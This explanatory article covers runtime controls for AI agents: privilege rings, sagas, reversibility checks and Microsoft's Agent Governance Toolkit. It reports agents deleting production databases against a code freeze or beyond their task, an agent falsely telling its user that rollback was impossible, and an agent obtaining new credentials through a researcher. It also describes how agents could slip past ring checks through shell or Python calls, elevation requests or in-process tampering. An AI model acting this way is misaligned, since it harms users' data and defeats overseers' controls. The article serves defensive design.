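# Privilege rings, sagas and reversibility checks: runtime controls for limiting and undoing the actions of AI agents

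## What an agent runtime controls and why undoing its actions is hard

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and calling tools over several steps. The tools may be a web browser, a file editor, a database or a hotel's booking system. The model only writes text, so to use a tool it writes a tool call, a structured request that names an outside function and gives the values to pass to it. For example, it might call a hotel-booking function with Lisbon as the city and the dates of a two-night stay. Another program, commonly called the runtime, then carries out the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that damaged their users' files, uses the program's other common name, the harness.

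The model and the runtime work in a loop. The runtime sends the user's request to the model, which returns a tool call. The runtime may ask the user for approval. It then runs the call and sends the result to the model, which writes the next call. A long session can repeat this loop hundreds of times. Many tools now connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for describing tools to agents, so developers don't have to write a separate connection for every pairing of agent and tool.

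A tool call that buys a train ticket has a side effect, meaning that it changes something outside the agent, while one that only looks up train times does not. Because the runtime stands between the model and the tool, it can inspect, delay or refuse a call regardless of the reasoning that led the model to write it. But it can control only what passes through it in a form it can interpret. Coding agents usually have a shell tool, which runs any command the model types, so an agent that a rule stops from reading or deleting a file with the built-in file tool may do the same thing with a shell command. This problem was a factor in 77 of the 290 public reports of file damage and leaks that Zhong and colleagues collected. Filtering the text of commands only partly solves it, because there are countless ways to delete a file.

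### Undoing a trip

Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a business trip. The agent places a refundable hold on a flight, books a hotel that charges a cancellation fee, reserves a rental car and sends the client an email confirming the dates. Then the user notices that the agent picked the wrong week.

The flight hold is easy to undo. The airline releases the seat and returns the deposit, which restores both the booking system and the user's bank balance. Returning the affected state to what it was before the action is called exact restoration, but it is exact only for the state that somebody chose to check. The refund does nothing for any other passenger who found the flight full during the hold and went elsewhere.

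Suppose an agent cancels a $200 hotel booking and the hotel keeps $40. The cancellation is a compensating action, a new action that offsets an earlier one but may not restore the exact state. Whether a $40 loss is acceptable depends on the user and the budget, so a program cannot determine it from the booking record.

Nobody can recall the email. The agent can send a correction, but the client has read the first message and may already have rearranged a week's plans because of it. If the message also contained the traveler's passport number, a correction would not undo the disclosure. An action is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state or adequately compensate for the effects, and disclosing a secret is the clearest example.

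Undoing an action can become harder with time. Many rental companies let customers cancel a car for free until shortly before pick-up and charge after that, so the same reservation may be free to cancel on Monday but incur a fee on Friday. The period during which an undo still works is its undo window. The order of steps matters too. If the agent had written to the client before discovering that the city had no cars left, the user would have been stuck with a promise and half a trip. A task with several steps therefore needs more than a separate undo for each step, and sagas address this problem.

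### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a company that sells AI-assisted programming. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change, but the agent deleted the live production database anyway. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page dates the deletion to 18 July. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

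When Lemkin asked about a rollback, the agent wrongly told him that it would not work in this case. As The Stack pointed out, Replit's documentation already described a rollback to an earlier checkpoint that covered database changes but discarded everything done since, including the user's own edits. Accounts of the recovery differ a little. Fortune reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while the Replit spokesperson Patrick Purvis, quoted in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, credited the checkpoints. On either account, the means of recovery existed before the mistake, and only the agent's false statement hid it. Replit then made the agent search the documentation before answering such questions. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, also announced an automatic separation of development and production databases, which addresses the cause more directly.

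The second case involved PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies and kept its database with Railway, a cloud hosting provider. On 24 April 2026, the date given on the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a coding agent from Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the firm's staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which held the production database and PocketOS's volume-level backups. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported for ABC News that the deletion took about nine seconds and removed three months of reservations along with new customer sign-ups.

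In its first replies, Railway indicated that it could recover neither the database nor any backup, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). But after its chief executive contacted Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, Railway restored the data within 30 minutes, apparently in full. Crane had announced the recovery by 27 April.

Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains how a single request could do so much. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine that opened the whole account, far more than the job required. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used the programming interface, where deletion took effect at once, with no undo. Railway also ran an MCP server with a fixed set of tools and short-lived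 tokens, but nothing forced the agent to use it. Since the incident, volume deletions by either route take effect only after 48 hours, as do backup deletions.

Lemkin had a way to undo what happened but believed he didn't. PocketOS used a platform with a 48-hour undo window, but its agent took a route that bypassed it. You can't tell whether an action is reversible from the operation's name (such as "delete volume"), because reversibility depends on how the action is run and what someone prepared in advance.

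*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) compares these two cases with a third. In February 2026, an agent working for DataTalks.Club ran a command that tears down cloud infrastructure, using an out-of-date record of what belonged to the project. It deleted the production database and its automated snapshots, the saved copies the owner would normally restore from. The data was recovered a day later from a copy that Amazon's support staff held internally. Kaya and colleagues observe that in all three cases, instructions to the agent did not prevent the damage, and a layer the agent could not reach saved the data. Two of the three agents had deleted the nearest backups along with the data, so a backup that the agent has permission to delete is a poor safeguard.

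Well-publicized rescues make the damage agents do look easier to undo than it is. Among the file incidents and demonstrated attacks whose recoverability Zhong and colleagues could establish, 40% were unrecoverable in whole or in part, 29% took the user substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to reverse. The sample leans toward bad outcomes, since few people report a mistake they reversed quickly, but it rules out the idea that a backup is usually available. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), which rebuilt reported agent incidents as controlled tests, found no attacker in 62 of the 72 incidents it counted with real-world harm. In those 62, an agent was carrying out its assigned task and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a database that two systems shared.

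A recovery plan also cannot rely on the agent to report damage. Zhong and colleagues found that in 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened. Kaya and colleagues tested mostly small open-weight models on nine database systems. In at least 20% of the trials that caused damage, the agent gave no usable account of it, mostly because it ran out of turns before reporting. Stronger models may report damage more reliably, but the user still needs a record kept by someone other than the agent.

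Unlike the trip, a deleted database can be restored if a copy exists elsewhere. Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, a company that sells a "rewind" feature for agents' changes to files and databases, told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions outside a company's own systems are harder to reverse. The hotel's fee and the client's inbox are outside the user's systems, so restoring a snapshot of those systems wouldn't change either.

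### Checking the result instead of the code

*GoEx* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from a group mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, is an early design for a runtime built around undo. The practice at the time was for a person to read and approve what a model proposed to do before it ran. But code is hard to read, and people read it badly when a model produces a lot of it. Looking at what the code did is often much easier, so *GoEx* proposes letting the action run and having the person judge the outcome, which it calls "post-facto validation". The paper compares this to baking, where you learn more by tasting the cake than by checking the recipe. It grants that an audit report is different, because the process itself may need checking.

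Letting an agent act unchecked is tolerable only if its mistakes do little harm, so the proposal relies on undo and damage confinement. Damage confinement limits the worst that can happen when an action can't be undone. For example, a user might let an agent read email but not send it, or accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but deny the agent access to their bank account.

GoEx looks for the undo in different ways depending on what the agent is changing:

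- **Web services.** The runtime looks up the reverse call in a table. If the table has no entry, it asks a language model to write one, then records whether it worked. The model may thus be wrong once for each new kind of call. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the calls listed there.
- **Databases.** The user chooses between two methods. The runtime can ask the model for a reversing operation and try it out on a miniature database in an isolated container, which lets other users keep working but carries no guarantee. Or it can hold the database transaction open until the user accepts or rejects the result, which is slower and certain.
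- **Files.** The same choice applies, with the version-control program Git supplying the certain method. Git tracks only the folder it manages, so GoEx confines the agent to that folder.

The transaction commits when the user accepts the result, meaning that its effects become final or reach the outside world. Until then, it can still be rolled back.

Patil and colleagues acknowledge that whether an action can be undone depends largely on access. Someone with full control of a database can restore almost anything in it, while an agent with an ordinary Gmail account can do only what Gmail allows. Preparation can partly make up for limited access. If the runtime copies an email before deleting it, the deletion becomes reversible.

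Damage confinement is the weaker support. GoEx chose which credentials to release by a simple text match on the user's request, so a request to send a Slack message released the Slack credentials but not the bank's. This achieves little for the trip, because the request would mention the flight, hotel, car and email, and the match would release all four credentials, including the one for the irreversible step. Allowing the model one mistake per kind of call has a similar flaw, because a single email to the wrong client does all the harm. Patil and colleagues offered a design and open questions but did not measure how often the generated undo calls worked. The lasting part of their design is that the runtime undoes the actions it can and restricts the rest in advance.

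### Rings, sagas and a kill switch in one package

Microsoft released its Agent Governance Toolkit as open-source software on 2 April 2026. The launch post, *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, compares running agents to running untrusted programs on a shared computer, a problem that operating systems solved decades ago. Processors run the core of the operating system in ring 0 and ordinary programs in an outer ring with less power. The toolkit applies this idea to agents through privilege rings, which are ranked levels of permission where a lower number means more power.

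At launch the toolkit had seven packages. One of them, Agent Runtime, combined the rings with sagas for multi-step tasks and a kill switch for stopping an agent in an emergency. Another, a policy engine called Agent OS, checked each action before it ran. The other five covered agents' identities and trust scores, operational reliability, regulatory compliance, plug-ins, and the training of models. A week later, *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), posted under a username on Microsoft's community site, described nine packages. The rings and sagas had moved to a separate package, Agent Hypervisor, while the kill switch stayed in Agent Runtime. Older and newer descriptions of the toolkit can therefore list the same control under different packages.

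Much of Microsoft's design applies before an agent acts, whereas GoEx put human judgment after the action. In mosiddi's example, an agent's attempt to delete a user record waits up to 30 minutes for two people to approve it. The rules supplied with the toolkit are samples, and mosiddi tells operators to review and adapt them before production use. Microsoft reports that the policy check takes less than a tenth of a millisecond in 99% of cases and that the code comes with more than 9,500 tests. These figures are evidence about the toolkit's speed and whether it does what its programmers intended, but not about how much harm it prevents.

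The post illustrates a saga with an agent that drafts an email, sends it and then updates a customer database. If the update fails, the runtime carries out compensating actions in reverse order. But the email has already been sent, and no compensating action can take it back.

There is still little research on recovery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys work on agents that keep memory, permissions and other state from one session to the next. It codes 435 works by the operations each one covers. Of these, 269 covered retrieving stored state and 200 covered writing it. Only 27, about 6%, provided any mechanism for rolling back decisions that the stored state had affected, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. The paper describes these counts as scoping estimates rather than a census. The 435 works also include surveys, benchmarks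 and older work from cognitive science, much of which had nothing to roll back, and this lowers the 6% figure. But most of the search rounds targeted rollback and related topics, which should have raised it.

The controls now in use or under study apply at different stages of an agent's work. Before an action, privilege rings limit which calls the agent may make, and reversibility checks assess whether anyone could undo the effect. While the task is under way, staging holds effects back inside the runtime, and a kill switch halts the agent. After an action has taken effect, sagas offset the finished steps of a failed task, and snapshots restore saved state.

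## How privilege rings match agents to actions

Privilege rings come from Multics, an operating system of the 1960s and 1970s that let many people share one computer. It had to let each person run programs without damaging other people's work or the system. Multics used eight rings, with ring 0 the most powerful, while most processors had only two modes, one for the operating system and one for everything else.

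Schroeder and Saltzer described how a processor could enforce this in *A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings*. The processor tracks which ring the current program is running in. Each block of memory has a record of which rings may read it, change it or run it as code, and the processor checks that record whenever a program refers to the block. The check is part of carrying out the instruction, so a program cannot skip it.

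Programs in outer rings still need services from inner ones, such as reading a file from a shared disk. If a program could jump to any point in the operating system's code, it could skip the check on whether the user may read the file and go straight to the code that fetches it. The hardware therefore allows calls from an outer ring only at fixed entry points, called gates, and the code behind each gate checks the request before acting on it.

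The x86 processors in most PCs and servers have four rings and a similar mechanism, the call gate. The operating system stores the address of each permitted entry point in a table, and a program can pick an entry but can't choose the address. Modern operating systems mostly use only rings 0 and 3. An ordinary program in ring 3 uses a special instruction to enter the kernel, the core of the system, which runs in ring 0. The program always enters at an address that the kernel has set.

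Microsoft's toolkit keeps the four levels and numbering of x86 rings, but its rings govern which tool calls an agent may make rather than which instructions and memory a program may use. Whether an agent may make a call depends mostly on whether anyone could undo the call's effect.

The alternative was role-based access control (RBAC), the usual method in company software, which grants permissions by role, such as accountant or administrator. Microsoft's *Use four execution rings instead of RBAC for runtime privilege* (2026), a short record of the decision, argues that fixed roles don't capture how risky an action is, whether it is reversible, or how trust in an agent declines. Microsoft wanted a few predictable levels matched to how much damage an action could do. It accepted that rings are coarser than roles and need more detailed permissions and approvals to supplement them.

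### The rule for an action's ring

The rules are in Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026), a draft specification numbered 1.0 and dated 17 May. (The similarly named Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* introduces a separate module for connecting policies to an agent's loop. It does not replace the ring rules.)

An agent that the runtime knows nothing about starts in Ring 3, and a higher trust score can move it to Ring 2 or Ring 1. No score gets an agent into Ring 0. By default, the rings carry these limits:

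| Ring | Intended for | Network | Files | Can start other programs | Tools at once | Calls per second (burst) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, Root | The runtime's own settings, and penalties | Yes | All | Yes | 32 | 100 (200) |
| 1, Privileged | Irreversible actions | Yes | All | Yes | 16 | 50 (100) |
| 2, Standard | Reversible actions | Listed destinations | Own folders and granted paths | Yes | 8 | 20 (40) |
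| 3, Sandbox | Reading and research | No | None | No | 2 | 5 (10) |

The burst figure is the number of calls an agent can make in rapid succession after a period without calls. For an agent in Ring 3, the limit is ten, and the runtime blocks the eleventh call until the allowance refills.

To find the ring that an action needs, the runtime reads a description of the action, in which someone has declared whether it is administrative, whether it only reads data, and whether its effects are fully, partly or not at all reversible. It then applies the first of these lines that fits:

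1. An administrative action needs Ring 0.
2. An irreversible action that changes something needs Ring 1.
3. A read-only action needs Ring 3.
4. Anything else needs Ring 2.

Reading an administrative setting needs Ring 0, because the first line applies before the third. A read-only action with no undo needs only Ring 3, because the second line covers only actions that change something.

The runtime then decides whether the agent may make the call. If the action needs Ring 0, the runtime refuses the call and notes that a human site reliability engineer, someone who keeps the company's systems running, must vouch for it through a separate channel. Otherwise, it allows the call only if the agent's ring number is no higher than the one the action requires. If an error occurs during the check, the runtime also refuses the call.

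A separate check limits access to the network, files and other programs, and it can conflict with the ring check in Ring 3. A flight search is read-only, so an agent in Ring 3 passes the ring check, but Ring 3 has no network access. If the search tool runs on a server with its own connection, the agent may not need one. If it runs inside the agent's sandbox, the search fails. The action's description has no field for the resources it uses, so whoever builds the runtime has to decide how to handle such cases. Microsoft's *Execution Sandboxing*, a tutorial for developers, gives agents in Ring 3 a web search tool and a file reader but describes the ring as having no network, which makes sense only if the tools make their own connections.

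### The trip, call by call

Suppose the agent arranging the business trip is in Ring 2, and someone has described each of its tools accurately. The last row is an extra call that shows an administrative action.

| Call | Declared as | Ring needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for flights | Read-only | 3 | Allowed |
| Place a refundable hold on a flight | Fully reversible | 2 | Allowed |
| Book the hotel, with a $40 cancellation fee | Partly reversible | 2 | Allowed |
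| Reserve the car | Fully reversible, or partly once free cancellation ends | 2 | Allowed |
| Email the client | Irreversible | 1 | Refused |
| Raise the agent's own call limit | Administrative | 0 | Refused |

This helps the user, whose agent had picked the wrong week. The agent could still have made three mistaken bookings, but undoing them would have cost $40, and the client would never have received the wrong dates. An agent in Ring 1 could also have sent the email, while a new agent in Ring 3 would have been stopped after the search.

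The runtime checks one call at a time, though, so the agent finds out that it can't email the client only after it has made the bookings. If the trip makes no sense without the client's agreement, someone has to send the message or cancel the bookings. A developer who knows the steps in advance can avoid this by working out the required rings before the agent starts, using only the action descriptions. But agents often choose their steps as they go, which leaves no complete list to check.

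### The hotel's cancellation fee

The hotel booking needs the same ring as the flight hold, despite the fee, because the fourth line of the rule covers any action that is at least partly reversible. An action's description can also include its undo function, undo window and compensation method, but none of these affects the ring.

Elsewhere in the specification, Microsoft gives actions a default risk weight of 0.2 if they are fully reversible, 0.65 if partly reversible and 0.95 if irreversible. The hotel booking therefore has more than three times the weight of the flight hold, but the rule for the required ring doesn't use these weights.

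The rule doesn't consider amounts of money, so a $4,000 fee would lead to the same ring as a $40 fee. It also doesn't add up losses across calls. An agent in Ring 2 can make a burst of 40 calls by default, and 40 mistaken hotel bookings would cost $1,600 to cancel. The same agent can't send a one-line thank-you email. Reversibility is a reasonable first guide to danger, but it can rank a large financial loss below a trivial message.

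The developer could declare the hotel booking irreversible, which would move it to Ring 1. The agent would then need as much privilege to book a room as to delete a database that has no backup, and an agent promoted to book the hotel could also send the email. It is probably better to leave the booking in Ring 2 and have the policy engine, the toolkit's separate rule checker, ask a person to approve any fee above a set amount. The developer could instead provide one booking tool that accepts only rooms with free cancellation and needs Ring 2, and another that accepts any room and needs Ring 1.

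### Calls that never reach the check

According to mosiddi, the runtime blocks an agent in Ring 2 that attempts a Ring 1 operation "just like a userspace process trying to access kernel memory" (userspace is where ordinary programs run). The comparison is fair for calls that reach the runtime, but the toolkit checks only the calls that someone has routed through it, whereas a processor checks every instruction a program runs. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes the toolkit as "application-layer middleware", meaning ordinary software between the agent and its tools, and states that it does not provide operating-system or hardware isolation.

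Suppose the trip agent can read a settings file that contains the access key for the company's email service. It can also run Python code through a tool that the developer has declared reversible. When the runtime refuses its call to the email tool, the agent writes a few lines of Python that use the key to send the message directly through the email service. The runtime checks this as a single call to the Python tool, which needs only Ring 2, and allows it. The email service accepts the key and delivers the email to the client.

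Ring 2's list of permitted network destinations could stop this if it leaves out the email service. But under Microsoft's specification, an empty list permits every destination, so the list doesn't protect an operator who never fills it in.

An agent can bypass the check without intending to evade it. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was only trying to fix an error. A runtime could have classed a "delete volume" tool as Ring 1 and refused it to an agent in Ring 2, but this agent called Railway's programming interface directly rather than through such a tool.

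A shell tool causes the same problem more simply. An ordinary tool call is like a call through a gate. An agent using a booking tool, for example, can choose the city and dates but can't change what the booking function does. A shell tool is like a gate that accepts any instructions the caller supplies, yet the developer has to give the whole tool one description. If it is marked reversible, an agent in Ring 2 can use it to permanently delete files, and if it is marked irreversible, an agent needs Ring 1 just to list the contents of a folder.

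Microsoft has been trying to inspect such calls more closely. Version 4.0.0, published on 1 June 2026, added interception of shell commands, a scanner for code that the sandbox runs, and policy checks that interpret database traffic, according to Microsoft's *Releases*. These should catch more of the obvious cases, but they still depend on recognizing a harmful command, whereas a processor can refuse access to a block of memory regardless of the program's purpose.

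The check's security also depends on where it runs. In May 2026 Microsoft (2026) described adding the toolkit's controls to an agent "in the same process", which means that the agent's program and the check share memory. A model that only writes tool calls can't exploit this. But if the runtime executes the model's Python code inside that process, the code could in principle change the variable that holds the agent's ring. Operating systems keep ordinary programs out of kernel memory to prevent this kind of tampering. An example in Microsoft's *Agent Runtime* passes the ring as part of the call, with "ring=2" beside the name of the tool, which is safe only if the agent can't influence that line. The notes for version 4.0.0 also list fixes for escapes from the toolkit's in-process sandbox and for calls that had bypassed authorization.

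### Making the runtime the only way out

The rings protect the outside world only if every call that can change it passes through the runtime. The toolkit can't guarantee this by itself, so the operator has to arrange it with other tools. Microsoft recommends containers (closed-off environments with their own files and processes), network rules and access management. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, by the security firm Sophos, gives similar advice. It assumes that an attacker will take control of the model, so the protection has to come from controls outside the model, such as separate processes, isolated credentials and filters on outgoing traffic.

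For the trip, the operator would run the agent's code in a container that holds no keys. The runtime would be elsewhere, keep the keys for the airline, hotel and email accounts, and add the right key to each call it approves. A network rule would let the agent's container connect only to the runtime. The Python code from the earlier example would then fail, because the agent would have neither the key nor a route to the email service. Each key should also have as few permissions as possible at the service itself, in case it leaks.

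The toolkit doesn't track which credentials an agent holds or revoke them when a task ends. In Microsoft's example, an agent receives an email token for one task and still has it during the next, which doesn't involve email. An attacker who takes over the agent during the second task gets the token too. Microsoft suggests using keys that expire quickly and storing them in a separate secret manager.

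Running the agent and the runtime in separate containers does not by itself force the agent to go through the runtime. One example in Microsoft's tutorial uses Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. It puts the two containers in one pod, a group of containers that share a network address, and gives the agent the runtime's address, but nothing in the example prevents the agent from connecting somewhere else. Ordinary Kubernetes network rules apply to a whole pod, so a rule that lets the runtime reach the airline would also let the agent reach it. The operator would need to use separate pods or force the agent's traffic through the runtime in some other way.

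For tools that use MCP, Microsoft's *Securing MCP* puts the check between the MCP client, the part of the agent's software that sends the calls, and the servers that provide the tools. The check allows each call, denies it or requires approval. A shell built into the agent doesn't use MCP, so this design wouldn't cover it. *Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)*, a proposal published through the Internet Engineering Task Force, also places enforcement outside the environment where the agent runs, to make it harder for the agent to influence decisions about itself. It adds a cryptographic receipt for each decision.

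Even when every call is checked, a combination of permitted calls can cause harm. In an example from Microsoft, an agent is allowed to read a database and send Slack messages, so it can post the customer list in a public channel. Under the ring rule, sending the message would require Ring 1, but an agent in Ring 1 passes both checks because the runtime doesn't check where the message's contents came from. Microsoft is working on policies that cover sequences of actions.

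### Where Microsoft's own pages disagree

The toolkit's documentation doesn't describe one consistent set of rings. Several of the differences would change what an agent can do:

| | Specification | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Names, from Ring 0 to Ring 3 | Root, Privileged, Standard, Sandbox | Kernel, Supervisor, User, Untrusted (mosiddi); System, Trusted, Standard, Sandboxed (Microsoft's runtime page) |
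| Number of rings | Exactly four | Adjustable (mosiddi) |
| Ring 0 through a high trust score | Never | Yes, with at least 900 points (mosiddi) |
| What determines an action's ring | Its declared properties | Its name, such as "file.read", unless the developer overrides it (Microsoft's tutorial) |
| Call limit in Ring 3 | 5 per second | 10 per minute (Microsoft's tutorial) |
| A call one ring above the agent's | Refused | Blocked in one example, logged and allowed in another (Microsoft's tutorial) |

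The Ring 0 difference is serious because mosiddi's version lets an agent in that ring modify the policies meant to restrain it. The specification forbids this no matter how trusted the agent is.

The last row is the most dangerous, because the boundary between Rings 1 and 2 separates irreversible actions from reversible ones. In the tutorial's sample code for handling every action, comments advise the developer to kill an agent that makes a critical breach, such as trying a Ring 0 action from Ring 3. For a gap of one ring, they advise logging the attempt and allowing it, since the agent "might be testing boundaries". The trip agent's email requires a ring one level above the agent's own, so a runtime built on this advice would send it. Developers should follow the specification on this point. They can check their installation by having an agent in Ring 2 attempt a harmless call that they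 have declared irreversible.

Privilege rings may not block anything in versions of the toolkit older than 3.6.0. The release notes for that version, dated 12 May 2026, refer to "privilege rings (previously stubs)" that now enforce real boundaries. A stub is placeholder code for an unfinished feature. Microsoft had presented the rings as part of the toolkit since its launch on 2 April.

### Speed, tests and prevented harm

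Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor*, the package's download page, reports that working out a ring takes an average of 0.3 microseconds. A longer sequence that includes opening a session, admitting an agent, recording three changes, running a saga step and closing the session takes 268 microseconds. Microsoft expects each governed interaction to take 5 to 50 milliseconds when several agents communicate across a network, mostly because of cryptographic checks and network delays. Models often take seconds to write a call, so users would rarely notice these delays.

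The package page also lists 34 tests for the rings. *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a third-party guide, counts 80 tests of whether the software conforms to the execution-control specification. Such tests can confirm, for example, that the runtime refuses an irreversible call from an agent in Ring 2, but not that a developer described a real tool correctly or that the agent had no other route to the same effect. The roadmap on the package page marks the rings as finished in the first quarter of 2026, before the release that turned them from stubs into working controls, so the project's own progress markers also need some caution.

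Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* credits the security firm Periculo with finding several ways in which agents could run without effective rules. For instance, the policy engine allows everything if nobody has loaded any policies, and a developer can register a tool under an unexpected name that the rules don't cover. These findings concern configuration and the policy engine more than the rings. In its assessment of the toolkit, the consultancy Rubin Lake cites another independent code review, whose reviewers found 15 ways around the controls but judged the architecture sound on paper.

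No independent group appears to have published a test of how much harm the rings prevent. A useful test would give agents the same tasks with and without the ring check, then count the irreversible mistakes, the legitimate calls that the runtime refused and the effects that reached the outside world without going through the runtime. Rubin Lake also found no production deployments to learn from. It advises companies to assume that the known bypasses work on their own systems until they have tested the exact version they use.

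## How agents gain and lose privilege, and the limits of four ranked levels

The runtime refused the trip agent's email because the agent was in Ring 2. An agent's ring depends on its trust score, a number from 0 to 1. Under Microsoft's specification, a score above 0.60 puts an agent in Ring 2, and Ring 1 requires a score above 0.95 and "consensus". The runtime receives consensus as a yes or no, with no definition of who has to agree. All other agents stay in Ring 3. An agent with a score of 0.97 but no consensus therefore gets Ring 2, the same as an agent with 0.61.

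These cut-offs are defaults, and mosiddi gives lower ones of 700 points out of 1,000 for Ring 1 and 400 for Ring 2, and does not mention consensus. An agent with a score of 0.86 is in Ring 2 under the specification, but 860 points on mosiddi's scale would put it in Ring 1, where it could take irreversible actions. Operators should check which numbers their version uses.

Agents can also lose privilege. The runtime demotes an agent if its latest score no longer qualifies it for its current ring. Microsoft only recommends this step, though it makes most of the other ring rules mandatory. On the toolkit's download page, Microsoft says the toolkit immediately demotes an agent that breaches its ring. According to mosiddi, if more than 1% of an agent's actions violate policy, the toolkit also restricts the agent until its record recovers.

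Demotion limits further harm, but it can also prevent an agent from undoing its earlier actions. Suppose the trip agent drops to Ring 3 after trying to send the email. Ring 3 allows only reading, so the agent can no longer cancel the hotel it booked a minute earlier. A person or the runtime has to cancel the booking instead.

### What goes into the score

The ring specification describes the score as reputation combined with "environmental factors" but gives no formula. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), the draft specification for the toolkit's identity component, has more detail. It scores agents from 0 to 1,000 in five categories. Policy compliance and security each count for 25% of the total, output quality for 20%, and efficient use of resources and cooperation with other agents for 15% each.

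Each report on an agent's behavior includes a grade from 0 (bad) to 1 (good), which updates the agent's score in one category through an exponential moving average. By default, the new score is 90% of the old score plus 10% of the new grade. A single grade of 0 for policy compliance therefore lowers the score in that category by a tenth. An agent with 860 points in every category would fall to 838.5 overall.

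Other rules change the total directly. A new agent starts with 500 points. By default, a positive signal adds 5, and each hour without one subtracts 2, down to a floor of 100. An agent can lose 100 points for a serious incident, and part of the penalty spreads to the agents it has worked with. If a direct contact counts as one step away, a frequent collaborator loses 15 points and that collaborator's own frequent contacts lose 7.5.

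Microsoft doesn't explain how to convert these points into the 0-to-1 score that sets the ring. If the runtime simply divides by 1,000, a new agent has a score of 0.50 and starts in Ring 3. It needs 21 positive signals to reach Ring 2, not counting the hourly loss. An idle agent with a score of 0.96 would fall to the Ring 1 cut-off in five hours, while one with 0.86 would keep Ring 2 for more than five days.

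If the software can't find an agent's score, it returns 500 by default. Microsoft lists this among the toolkit's safe failures, but it would make an agent that had fallen to 200 points look like a new agent in good standing.

An agent can also gain privilege when another agent vouches for it. In an example from Microsoft, an agent with a score of 0.92 vouches for one with 0.45, which then gets Ring 2. If the second agent breaks the rules, both lose trust. In *Engineering the Agent Hypervisor*, a post announcing the software, Siddique expects such shared penalties to make agents refuse work from peers with low scores. A lower score reduces what an agent may do next, but there is no reason to assume a language model will act to protect its score, so agents will refuse such work only if a developer builds the refusal into them or the runtime.

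### Temporary elevation

Sometimes an agent needs more privilege for a single step. Unix systems have long handled this with sudo, a command that lets a user run one program as the administrator. The toolkit's version, called elevation, moves an agent to a more powerful ring for a limited time. Microsoft sets these default conditions:

| | Ordinary assignment | Temporary elevation |
|---|---|---|
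| Ring 2 | Score above 0.60 | Score of at least 0.50 |
| Ring 1 | Score above 0.95, and consensus | Score of at least 0.85, and a sponsor's attestation |
| Ring 0 | Never | Never |
| Duration | Until the score changes enough | 5 minutes by default, 1 hour at most |

An elevation request lists the agent, its session, its current ring, the requested ring, a duration, a reason and the agent's trust score. A request for Ring 1 also includes an attestation, which is a sponsor's statement supporting the request. The runtime refuses the request if the agent already has an elevation in that session, and it shortens any duration over an hour to one hour.

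Suppose the trip agent has a score of 0.86. This is well below what ordinary assignment requires for Ring 1, so the runtime blocks its email to the client. The agent then requests elevation with a sponsor's attestation. Because its score is above 0.85, it gets Ring 1 for five minutes and can send the email. The agent hasn't changed, but elevation requires a score 0.10 lower than ordinary assignment does, and one sponsor's statement instead of consensus.

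A newcomer with a score of 0.50 can move from Ring 3 to Ring 2 in the same way, without a sponsor. A failed lookup also returns 500 points, so an agent with a very poor record might qualify too.

Without elevation, an operator whose agent sends one important email a day might put the agent in Ring 1 permanently. Elevating it for five minutes a day is far better, because a mistake or an attack at any other time would still be subject to the Ring 2 limits. But sending an email takes about a second, so the time limit does little to constrain the email itself. The elevation also covers every Ring 1 action, and the runtime doesn't check the agent's calls against the reason it gave. An agent that gives "email the client about the trip" as its reason could spend the five minutes deleting files.

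Whether the sponsor justifies the lower score depends on who the sponsor is and what they have seen. The specification requires only that the attestation text be present. Microsoft doesn't say how to verify it, who may write it or which action it covers. If the agent's own code can fill in the attestation or the trust score in the request, that field is worthless as a safeguard. The runtime should take the score from its own records and check that an authorized person signed the attestation for that request. *Agentic AI Privilege Elevation Policy*, part of the security company Keeper's product documentation, offers approvals, a stated justification and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

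Even a real person can be a weak check if the agent controls what that person sees. Microsoft describes an early test of its Azure SRE Agent, which helps run cloud services. When the agent's short-lived GitHub credential expired, it worked out the login procedure from its own source code, asked a researcher to complete the login and saved the new credentials. The researcher in effect approved a way around the agent's controls. A sponsor should see the exact email and recipient, and approving that email would then be simpler than approving five minutes of Ring 1.

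While an elevation is active, the runtime uses the elevated ring instead of the agent's ordinary one. If the agent's score collapses during that time, its ordinary ring drops, but under Microsoft's rule the elevated ring remains until it expires or someone revokes it. Software that responds to a falling score therefore needs to revoke the elevation as well. Expiry also depends on the operator's system regularly calling a clock function.

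For now, this matters mainly to people building on the specification. According to Microsoft's sandboxing tutorial, the public preview denies every elevation request, and the feature requires the Enterprise edition. The tutorial's sample request also omits the trust score, and a missing score is grounds for refusal under the specification.

### Agents that create other agents

An agent can delegate part of its task to another agent, usually called a child. Microsoft forbids a child from being in a more privileged ring than its parent. Otherwise, an agent in Ring 2 could get around its restrictions by creating a child in Ring 1. A similar rule in the identity specification caps the child's trust score, so an agent can't gain trust by creating a new copy of itself.

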